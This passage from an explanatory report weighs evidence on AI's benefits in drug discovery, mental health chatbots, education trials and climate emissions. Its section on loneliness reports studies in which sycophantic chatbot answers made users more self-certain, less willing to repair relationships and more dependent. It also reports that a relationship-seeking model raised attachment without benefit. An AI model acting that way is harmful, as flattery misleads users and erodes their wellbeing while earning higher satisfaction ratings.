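These stages add up to about nine or ten years, excluding any gap before Phase 2a. If AI had found the drug instantly, the total would have fallen by only about a sixth. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) that the company usually needs 9 to 18 months to find a candidate, after which "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The Phase 3 trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks, and no model can shorten that period. Insilico did save time by going straight from Phase 2a to Phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*, but this was a business decision, and it means starting a large trial with less evidence that the drug works.

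The evidence so far is promising but limited. Phase 2a had 71 patients, of whom 17 received a placebo and 18 received the highest daily dose as a single pill. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the amount of air that patients in this high-dose group could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks. The published results show a fall of about 20 millilitres in the placebo group, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. Lung capacity is also only an indirect measure of how long and how well patients live.

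Rentosertib provides little evidence on whether better frontier models bring larger benefits, because Insilico found the drug with its own specialised platform before ChatGPT was released. Frontier models might now do some of this work more cheaply, but faster design could just lengthen the queue for trials, much as AI has left scientists with a backlog of untested hypotheses.

Choosing better drug candidates would help more than designing them faster, because most candidates fail. At American success rates for 2011–2020, as reported by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, about 52 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 pass it, 15 pass Phase 2, and eight win approval. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023, of which 21 had succeeded. Of the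 ten that had completed Phase 2, four had succeeded.

If 87.5% of drugs passed Phase 1 and later success rates stayed the same, about 13 in 100 would reach approval instead of eight. This assumes that the additional drugs that pass Phase 1 are as likely to work as the rest. The Phase 1 result suggests that AI helps to design safe molecules, though companies that use AI may also have picked well-understood targets. Four successes out of ten in Phase 2 are too few to tell whether AI also chooses drugs that work better, since the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. A more capable model could make the largest difference in Phase 2, where drugs usually fail because scientists have misunderstood the disease.

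### Chatbots as therapy

Trials of therapy chatbots measure patient outcomes directly, by tracking symptoms. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College had trained on dialogues written by experts. They assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to four weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list. Among people with depression, symptom scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list.

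Heinz and colleagues reported an effect on depression of 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is large for any psychological treatment. Dividing the difference in average improvement by the spread of individual changes gives a smaller figure, about 0.6. The effects on anxiety and eating disorders were also substantial. However, the comparison group was on a waiting list and knew they were getting nothing, which tends to make a treatment look better than a comparison with another activity would. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed at risk, which developers of ordinary chatbots do not routinely do.

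Therabot used older, smaller models than the frontier systems of its time, so careful training for one purpose can evidently matter more than general capability. Weak evidence suggests that more flexible models help. A meta-analysis by Han Li and colleagues (2023), in *npj Digital Medicine*, found that chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.64 standard deviations, and that chatbots that wrote their own replies had larger effects than those that chose from prepared ones. But few of the trials used generative models, and the trials differed in many other ways. The chatbots had no clear effect on general wellbeing.

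### Loneliness and everyday use

Most people who talk to AI about their feelings use a general chatbot, not one designed as a treatment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than open-ended ones did. Voices seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage faded among people who used them heavily.

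People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. This does not show that heavy use caused harm, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether moderate use was better than none.

Making a model more engaging does not seem to make it more helpful. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this with 3,532 participants in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking, while leaving its abilities largely unchanged. A moderately relationship-seeking version was the most appealing and produced the most attachment. Yet a month of regular use brought no detectable benefit to participants'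 psychological or social health.

The harm from flattery is clearer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 people discussed personal conflicts. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Satisfaction ratings would therefore have favoured the more harmful model, and surveys that estimate AI's value to households might do the same.

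The most serious harms are unlikely for any one user but can affect many people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their distress, but the way a model responds could help or harm many people at risk.

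OpenAI reported that experts found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In an automated test, the updated model behaved as intended in 91% of such conversations, compared with 77% for the version of GPT-5 released two months earlier. That improvement probably came mostly from training aimed at these conversations rather than from greater general capability. The tests measured only the models' answers, so they do not show whether fewer people came to harm.

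## Testing the gain in education

Marks for work done with AI are a poor guide to its benefit in education, because schools mainly want pupils to learn what they can later do on their own. A pupil who asks a chatbot to solve ten equations will hand in correct answers but may be no better at solving equations alone. Researchers therefore need to measure both how well pupils perform with AI and how much they know without it, because one can improve while the other gets worse.

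*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of GPT-4, a frontier model at the time. The trial took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and the rest without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test taken alone. Pupils with the version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI.

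The tutoring version avoided the harm, but it produced no gain in learning even though it greatly improved pupils' performance during practice. GPT-4 is far behind current models, but its weaknesses do not explain the result. Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils used the chatbot as a crutch, and pupils could rely at least as heavily on a more capable model.

### How large an effect to expect

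Because tests differ, researchers usually express gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils' scores are spread:

effect size = (average score with AI − average score without AI) / standard deviation of scores

If the standard deviation on a test is 15 points, an effect of 0.1 raises a pupil's score by 1.5 points, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 54th percentile. An effect of 0.3 would raise the score by 4.5 points and move the same pupil to the 62nd percentile.

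School interventions rarely achieve more than this. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites a median effect of 0.10 standard deviations across randomised trials in schools. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average at about 0.3 for human tutoring and at 0.05 to 0.20 for maths practice software without a language model. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* notes that attempts to replicate the psychologist Benjamin Bloom's 1984 result for one-to-one tutoring average about 0.5. Bloom reported a gain of two standard deviations, which enthusiasts for AI tutors often cite.

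Some reports convert effects into years of schooling, which can make them sound much larger. According to a World Bank estimate cited in the same article, a year of school in low- and middle-income countries raises literacy by only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations then becomes "one and a half to two years" of progress, mostly because pupils there learn little in a normal year. Effects also tend to be larger on tests written to match the lessons than on broad standard tests.

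### Five large trials

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria. First-year senior secondary pupils learned English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. They attended twelve 90-minute sessions in computer labs, where teachers guided the work.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and its partner Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers were to use Guided Learning, a teaching mode of Google's Gemini, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks.

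Oreopoulos and Low followed remedial maths classes in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years. They randomly chose grades within each school to practise on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in 2023 using GPT-4 and designed it to ask guiding questions instead of giving answers.

Two other trials, both at universities, produced opposite results. Li and colleagues encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, ranging from tutors for exam practice to role-play with simulated clients, and randomly chose which classes would start a term later. The trial covered 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested access to an AI tutor built into existing courses at the University of Maryland,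 with 2,379 students and 30 instructors.

| Trial | AI tool | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| De Simone and colleagues, Nigeria | Copilot, running on GPT-4 | 0.31 higher |
| *Teaching with Gemini*, Sierra Leone | Gemini's Guided Learning | 0.26 higher |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Khanmigo | 0.06 to 0.08 higher per school year |
| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | Tools designed by instructors | 0.26 to 0.32 higher |
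| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | Tutor built into courses | 0.37 lower |

The table does not show larger effects for newer models, but the trials differ too much for this to count against the forecast. Pupils in the Nigerian programme received up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, so the effect of 0.31 includes the benefit of extra lessons. In Tennessee, most comparison pupils were in schools that already used other practice software, which left less room for improvement. The effect in Sierra Leone is also imprecise, since its p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.49.

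The positive result at the 19 universities may partly reflect the effort instructors put into redesigning their courses. They had technical support and a platform for sharing ideas, while the comparison classes were taught as before. Instructors who redesigned a course without AI might also have improved it. Li and colleagues cite an average gain of 0.47 standard deviations from active learning in undergraduate science and mathematics.

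In Maryland, students with the tutor participated much less in their courses' online activities (by 0.90 standard deviations), which suggests that the tutor displaced other study. The fall in grades is less certain. The figure of 0.37 comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses the fall was 0.29, with weaker evidence (p < 0.10). The study also had only 30 instructors, so a few unusual classes could change the result considerably.

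Li and colleagues attribute their better result to letting instructors decide how to use AI. The contrast with Maryland fits that explanation, but the universities, courses and measures differed too. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports another contrast, between a maths tutor that showed promise with struggling middle-school pupils and an AI assistant that lowered college students' grades.

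### Pupils who do not ask for help

The Tennessee trial shows most clearly why access to a capable tutor may change little. In the second year, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of exercise sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

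The gain was about what Oreopoulos and Low would have expected from the same practice without AI. Even if a better model doubled what a pupil learned from each conversation, a pupil who wrote to the tutor in 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake would get no help from it in the other 83%.

In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically when a pupil started an exercise, but the share of sessions in which pupils wrote to it did not detectably change. After the trial ended, Khan Academy redesigned the tutor to take a more active part throughout practice, so the trial did not test that version. Oreopoulos and Low think that voice, vision or a memory of each pupil might also get more pupils to talk to the tutor. Some of these features require more capable models, so pupils' motivation and the tutor's capability are not entirely separate explanations.

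In Sierra Leone, teachers led the lessons and 69% of pupils engaged with Guided Learning, more than the researchers had expected. This shows that trials of the same kind of tool can measure very different things depending on who decides when pupils use it, but it does not show that teachers caused the larger effect in Sierra Leone.

### AI working with a human tutor

A human tutor can also supervise the AI or take advice from it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. Pupils who got the first question on a topic wrong either were given a written hint or chatted with a tutor. A human tutor wrote the messages in some chats, while in others LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted them and a human tutor checked each one before sending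 it.

| Help after a mistake | Corrected the mistake on the next try | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human tutor checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The gains shrank when pupils had to work alone. LearnLM's advantage over a written hint was 28 percentage points on the question the pupil had just discussed, but 10 points on the next topic. Its advantage over human tutors on the next topic could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to 12.4 points.

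Greater factual accuracy could hardly have improved these results. The tutors found factual errors in five of the 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted. They changed about a quarter of the messages, most often to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. Another fifth of the changes concerned tone. A model with the same mathematical ability might therefore teach better if it were better at judging when to stop asking questions. AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* describes a follow-up trial with 1,200 pupils that will test whether the gains build up over a term and appear on an independent standardised test.

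Tutor CoPilot, developed at Stanford University, advises human tutors during lessons. Wang and colleagues tested it with about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, and found that pupils were four percentage points more likely to master a topic when their tutor had access to it. The gain was nine points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The results first appeared in 2024, so the tool used a much weaker model than current ones, but it could already suggest useful questions that inexperienced tutors might not have thought of.

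### Changing the model and keeping the teaching the same

Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the forecast in *StudentBench*. In summer 2026, they randomly assigned 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 24, to an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated videos. The tutoring was for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school. All the AI tutors used the same software and, for each section of the exam, the same instructions. Participants took matched tests without AI before and after the hour.

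The table shows some of the 12 AI tutors that taught both the mathematical and the verbal section.

| Tutor | Average gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest reasoning setting tested | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 | 13.4 to 17.9 |
| Human tutors | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.5 | 11.1 to 15.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 | 10.7 to 15.5 |
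| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 | 10.9 to 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.6 | 9.8 to 15.4 |
| No tutoring | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 |

Participants with AI tutors gained about six points more than those without tutoring, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations of test scores. But Northcutt and colleagues detected no difference among the AI tutors (p = 0.755).

The study does not rule out a difference between the models. Participants with GPT-5.5 Pro gained 2.7 points more than those with the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and the published intervals imply a range of about -0.3 to 5.7 points for that difference. GPT-5.5 Pro could therefore add twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini to what people learn without a tutor, or no more. The study also tested only recent models, so it can't show how much AI tutoring has improved since GPT-4.

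The models did differ on other measures. Experts preferred lesson plans by Anthropic's Opus models, yet people taught by Opus 5 gained no more than those taught by much cheaper models. Participants disputed about 11% of GPT-5.4 mini's answers to its own mathematical practice problems, the highest rate of any tutor, but learned about as much as people taught by other models.

Researchers who don't measure learning could therefore easily overestimate the benefit of a better model. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) reports that larger models' replies generally received higher ratings for teaching quality. In *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025), a larger version of Meta's Llama produced larger gains than a smaller one, but the pupils were also language models.

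The results were probably similar partly because the GRE requires no mathematics beyond high-school algebra, which all these models handle well. Differences might be larger in advanced subjects. Slower replies may also have offset some of the benefit of stronger models. GPT-5.5 Pro typically took 31 seconds to reply, compared with two seconds for GPT-5.4 mini. In mathematics, participants who got faster replies sent more messages, and those who sent more messages solved more practice problems and learned more. These are only correlations, and across the 12 tutors, reply time was unrelated to the average gain.

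The comparison with human tutors also needs care. Each participant received $50 for completing a session, whereas the pupils in Tennessee could ignore their tutor. No group spent the hour practising alone, so the six-point gain may come partly from practice. Bastani and colleagues found that practising alone worked about as well as practising with an AI tutor.

Repeating this comparison in schools would require a very large trial. If two models differed by 0.05 standard deviations, researchers would need about 6,300 pupils per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming they assigned pupils individually and had no earlier scores to adjust for. Assigning whole classes would require more pupils, while adjusting for earlier scores would reduce the number.

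### Better models also do more of the homework

Better AI can reduce learning by making practice easier to avoid. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed 52 studies of generative AI in education that were designed to identify cause and effect. They concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it does their work for them, though neither use consistently improves learning.

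One study in the review shows how the range of things AI can do may affect learning. Rismanchian and colleagues examined a maths platform with text problems, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, and graph problems, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students began to spend less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. They also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. FutureEd, an American education think tank, notes that the study has not yet been peer reviewed.

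Current models can read graphs from a photograph, so the graph problems now offer much less protection. If students respond as they did before, a more capable model could extend the loss to more kinds of homework. A school can set its own AI tutor to withhold answers, but its students can open another chatbot on their phones.

The same kind of model can also help students learn. Walker and colleagues cite two studies in which American college students learned unfamiliar material with general-purpose chatbots and did better on later tests taken without AI. In one, by Contractor and Reyes, students who mainly used AI to draft an essay wrote better essays while they had it, but the gain disappeared when they wrote a later essay alone. The students chose how to use the AI, so the kind of use may not have caused the difference.

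It is also unclear how long any gain lasts. Some studies in the review found that gains lasted for three days to a week, but the reviewers found no evidence on whether they last longer.

### Teachers' time

AI can also help pupils indirectly by saving teachers time. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that teachers who used AI spent less time planning lessons without lowering the quality of the lessons. In the studies that Walker and colleagues later added, teachers with AI drafts gave pupils more and better feedback in the same time. But Stanford's *Artificial intelligence in K–12 schools* points out that pupils benefit from time saved on planning only if teachers spend it on something that helps pupils.

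A study in Turkey suggests that saving teachers time can even harm pupils. FutureEd describes an experiment by Alp Sungu and colleagues with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in spring 2025. Walker and colleagues report that giving teachers an AI support tool reduced pupils' motivation and confidence, and lowered achievement among pupils of weaker teachers. Sungu thinks teachers may have used AI to produce worksheets and lesson plans with little input of their own.

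Tutor CoPilot, by contrast, most helped the pupils of the weakest tutors. Walker and colleagues suggest that the tools may require different amounts of expertise. Tutor CoPilot offers a specific suggestion during a conversation, whereas a teacher who asks a chatbot for a whole lesson has to spot the lesson's flaws. A more capable model might produce better lessons, but the teachers who rely on it most may be the least able to judge whether the lessons are better.

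### Who has access

The cost of the model is unlikely to keep AI tutoring from poorer pupils. In *StudentBench*, an hour with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, cost about seven cents, compared with $75 for a human tutor and $21 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Twelve sessions with Gemma would cost about 80 cents per pupil. A $200 tablet shared by four pupils for four years costs $12.50 per pupil each year, before electricity, an internet connection and repairs. The Nigerian programme also needed computer labs and teachers to run the sessions.

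Progress in AI can still widen access by making small models good enough to teach, which would let pupils benefit from rising capability without using the most capable model. But Fesler and colleagues warn that AI will narrow gaps between pupils only if poorer school districts can afford tools designed for education.

Access alone may still favour pupils who already do well. Oreopoulos and Low cite evidence that better-off families are more likely to take up free educational resources, and that the median American user of Khan Academy practises for only a few hours a year. In Maryland, the estimated losses were larger among students whose parents had not been to university. In another study that Walker and colleagues reviewed, students learned most from AI if they were already skilled at writing prompts and checking the answers. If confident pupils gained 0.2 standard deviations from AI and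 struggling pupils gained 0.05, both groups would benefit, but the gap between them would grow by 0.15.

A government that introduces AI tutors nationally could measure both the average gain and the gap by choosing at random which schools start first. Li and colleagues used a one-term delay in this way. The Sierra Leone trial shows that random assignment is practical where schools have few resources. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the trial had the education ministry's support. A national programme would also be large enough to give some schools an older model and others a newer one, while keeping lessons and teacher training the same.

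## Testing the gain for the climate

Researchers can run a trial of AI in a building or a fleet of vans, but not on the world's emissions. To estimate AI's effect on the climate, they have to draw up a balance:

net reduction = emissions avoided with AI − emissions from running AI − emissions from extra consumption

Extra consumption comes partly from the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because AI has made it cheaper. If AI route planning cuts a van's fuel use per kilometre by 10%, but cheaper deliveries lead to 3% more driving, total fuel use falls by 7.3% (0.90 × 1.03 = 0.927). If driving rises by more than about 11%, the van burns more fuel than before.

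Avoided emissions are the least certain term in the balance because, unlike data centres' electricity use, they cannot be measured directly. They are also the largest term in most published estimates.

### Emissions that AI could avoid

The best-known estimate comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Its *Energy and AI* (2025) examines what would happen if factories, vehicles and buildings widely adopted existing AI applications. The IEA's summary page, *AI and climate change*, puts the potential reduction at 1,400 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 in 2035. That is about 5% of energy-related emissions in that year, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), so total energy-related emissions would be around 28,000 Mt.

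The IEA took savings from real projects and scaled them up to whole sectors. Better control of heating and air conditioning, for example, can save around 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can make vehicles 5–10% more efficient. According to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, the calculation allows for regions that lack digital infrastructure, but assumes that many other barriers disappear. Scaling up may overstate the potential, because the first firms to adopt a tool are often those with the most to gain, and firms rarely publicise projects that failed. On the other hand, the IEA left out any new discoveries AI might bring.

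The 1,400 Mt figure is not a forecast. The IEA says there is "currently no momentum that could ensure the widespread adoption" of these applications, and that their total effect in 2035 could be marginal.

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, gave a much larger figure, 3,200 to 5,400 Mt of CO2-equivalent a year by 2035. CO2-equivalent also counts other greenhouse gases, such as methane from cattle.

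| Sector | What they assume AI will do | Reduction in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Raise the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20% through better forecasting and grid management | 1,800 Mt |
| Meat and dairy | Make alternative proteins tastier and, in the most ambitious case, as cheap as meat and dairy | 900–3,000 Mt |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Increase vehicle sharing, make batteries cheaper and find better sites for chargers | 500–600 Mt |

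Only transport appears in both studies, which explains part of the difference between them. Their methods also differ. Stern and colleagues assumed that new products spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. They rated each product's affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-point scale and weighted the ratings. They then used the result to estimate the product's market share in 2035, with and without AI, from a curve based on similar technologies.

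AI's contribution therefore depends on how much the researchers think it will improve the ratings. In the most ambitious case for food, they assume that AI makes every alternative protein as cheap as the product it replaces, and the market share of these proteins reaches 27–50%, compared with 8–14% without AI. That case accounts for up to 3,000 of the 5,400 Mt, and no experiment has shown that AI can achieve it.

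The estimate for power is also demanding. Sunlight and wind limit what a solar or wind farm can produce. If AI raised useful output only by preventing waste, a 20% gain would be possible only where the grid currently wastes at least a sixth of the potential output. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a summary of the IEA's 2025 study, reports that using 1% more renewable power would avoid 120 Mt by 2035. At that rate, avoiding 1,800 Mt would take a 15% increase. That is within the assumed maximum, but AI would have to come close to that maximum almost everywhere.

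Stern and colleagues criticise earlier estimates by Microsoft and PwC and by Google and BCG because companies that sell AI produced them without disclosing all their methods. Stern and colleagues' own data are not public either, so other researchers cannot fully check how much their result depends on particular ratings.

Neither study tests whether the benefit grows with capability. The IEA considered only existing applications, and Stern and colleagues considered AI in its current form. Either estimate could be too low for more capable models, but the studies don't show by how much.

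### Electricity use and emissions of data centres

More is known about AI's electricity use than about its benefits for the climate. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA (2026) estimated the electricity use of all data centres from the number of servers that manufacturers ship and the power each one draws.

| Year | Central estimate, in terawatt-hours (TWh) | Range of IEA cases |
|---|---|---|
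| 2023 | 360 | |
| 2024 | 416 | |
| 2025 | 485 | |
| 2030 | 945 | 833–1,008 |
| 2035 | 1,193 | 942–1,637 |

Data centres used slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, nearly half of it in the United States. Much of the electricity data centres used went to work unrelated to AI, such as storing files and running websites. But electricity use by centres that specialise in AI grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects them to account for about half of all data centres' electricity use by 2030.

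Generating electricity for data centres caused about 180 Mt of CO2 in 2024. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects around 350 Mt in 2035. Emissions would roughly double while electricity use nearly triples, because the IEA expects power to become cleaner. If each unit of electricity still caused as much CO2 as in 2024, the 2035 figure would be about 515 Mt. IEA staff writing in RiEnergia, an Italian energy magazine, estimate emissions of up to 500 Mt if people adopt AI rapidly.

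The IEA expected renewables to supply half of the additional electricity, with gas and coal also growing until the end of the decade, according to Changemakr Asia. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. They have also agreed to buy power from small nuclear reactors, but the first will not start running until around 2030. Some American developers are building their own gas plants because a grid connection would take too long. The IEA thinks such plants could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts (GW) by 2030.

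These emissions figures leave out backup generators. *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*, from e-mc2.gr, notes that they also leave out emissions from making chips and the steel and cement in the buildings.

### More capable models and energy per task

The energy needed for a simple request has fallen fast. Google reported that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier. Even at 1 watt-hour each, ten billion requests a day would use less than 4 TWh a year, or under 1% of what data centres use.

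More capable AI has increased demand for electricity because people can give it longer jobs. The IEA estimated that the chips running one open-weight model used about 0.05 watt-hours for a short text reply. Its estimate for a moderately complex agent task, in which the model reasoned at length and made four to six calls in sequence, was about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much. If the ten billion daily requests all became such agent tasks, they would use about 183 TWh a year, equal to 38% of the electricity used by all data centres in 2025.

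The estimate for agents is only accurate to an order of magnitude, and efficiency will keep improving. But electricity use by data centres grew by more than a third between 2023 and 2025, even as energy per request fell rapidly. AI has its own rebound effect, because cheaper requests encourage people to make more of them.

An agent task may well be worth the energy it uses. If it replaces several hours of work in a heated office, it could even reduce emissions, as long as the worker doesn't spend those hours in the same office doing something else.

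### Extra consumption elsewhere in the economy

Rebound effects could undo part of the savings in other sectors. The IEA gives the example of people switching from public transport to self-driving cars. Total emissions could rise even if each car drove more efficiently than a human would.

Stern and colleagues did not include rebound effects, or AI's effect on activities that cause high emissions. Oil and gas companies, for example, use AI to analyse underground deposits and run their equipment. This can reduce emissions, such as by finding methane leaks, but cheaper extraction may also lead people to burn more fuel. Stern and colleagues note that rebound can also help the climate if people use the energy AI saves to capture carbon.

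AI could also raise emissions by making people richer. The IEA used OECD economic modelling to examine a scenario in which AI raises global GDP by 1.3% to 3.8% by 2035. Energy demand would then be 0.9% to 2.6% (6 to 19 exajoules) higher, while AI could save about 14 exajoules. If emissions rose by the same percentage as energy demand, that would add roughly 250 to 730 Mt of CO2. The true figure may be lower, because much of the growth would be in countries and industries that use relatively little fossil fuel.

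### A balance for 2035

The IEA warns against adding these estimates together because they differ greatly in scope and certainty. A rough calculation can still show which terms matter most. The table uses the IEA's potential of 1,400 Mt, with illustrative assumptions for the share achieved and the share lost to rebound.

| Mt of CO2 in 2035 | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
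| Share of potential achieved | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Emissions avoided | 1,400 | 700 | 140 |
| Share of savings lost to rebound | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Emissions from rebound | −140 | −210 | −70 |
| Emissions from data centres | −280 | −350 | −500 |
| **Net reduction** | **980** | **140** | **−430** |
| Emissions from faster economic growth | −250 | −490 | −730 |
| **Net reduction including growth** | **730** | **−350** | **−1,160** |

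The calculation overstates AI's emissions by attributing all data-centre emissions to AI, but it leaves out the emissions from making chips and constructing buildings. The 280 Mt figure is the IEA's central estimate, scaled down to match the agency's lowest case for electricity use.

Adoption matters most, because raising the share of the potential achieved from 10% to 100% avoids another 1,260 Mt before rebound, whereas the estimates for data centres differ by only 220 Mt. If 30% of savings are lost to rebound, AI has to achieve about 36% of its potential to offset data-centre emissions of 350 Mt, and 86% to offset the middle estimate of growth as well.

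Economic growth from AI matters for predicting emissions, but the extra income is also a benefit, and governments could use some of it to pay for cleaner energy. The unfavourable case is unlikely because it combines fast economic growth from AI with very little use of AI to save energy.

The balance looks much better with Stern and colleagues' estimates. Even a tenth of the potential cuts they estimate, 320 to 540 Mt, would roughly match data-centre emissions, before counting any rebound. With the IEA's figures, the results range from a cut of about 3% in energy-related emissions to an increase of about 4%. AI could therefore help or harm the climate, but on these figures it would not determine how much the world warms.

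### Which kind of AI avoids the emissions

The balance covers AI as a whole, but most applications that avoid emissions use specialised models, while much of the growth in electricity use comes from general-purpose ones. Controlling a building's heating, for example, does not require a model that can write essays. The IEA notes that small specialised models increasingly match or beat older general-purpose models on narrow tasks while using far less energy.

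A traditional weather forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses a supercomputer to solve the equations of physics for each cell. An AI weather model instead learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. Training it takes a lot of computing, but each forecast then takes little. The IEA reports that AI has made forecasts more accurate and reduced the computing they need. Electricity companies use such forecasts to predict how much solar and wind power they will have.

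Specialised models also help to run grids and search for materials. Google DeepMind reported in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, that machine learning could make wind power about 20% more valuable by reducing the need for standby power. The IEA estimates that AI could free as much as 175 GW of capacity in existing transmission lines. DeepMind's GNoME identified more than two million theoretical crystal structures, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar cells. But researchers still have to make and test the materials, a step that also limits what AI can do elsewhere in science.

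If the savings come from models like these, a more capable GPT or Claude may add little to them. In the middle case above, 490 Mt of savings remain after rebound. Nobody has measured how much of that comes from general-purpose models. If AI-focused data centres cause half of the 350 Mt of data-centre emissions and mostly run general-purpose models, those models would have to produce over a third of the savings to offset their own emissions.

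General-purpose models could still help engineers build and use the specialised ones, as they already help scientists. The task in METR's pilot was to make a program run faster. Engineers face similar problems when they simulate a power grid or a turbine, so better models may save time there too.

More capable AI systems may also help with the main obstacle to adoption. In an IEA survey of energy companies, a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using AI. A coding agent might let a factory's engineers connect its sensors to control software without hiring specialists. A better agent could then avoid more emissions even if the control software stayed the same. This is the strongest reason to expect the climate benefit to grow with capability, but the evidence comes from programming and research, not measured energy savings.

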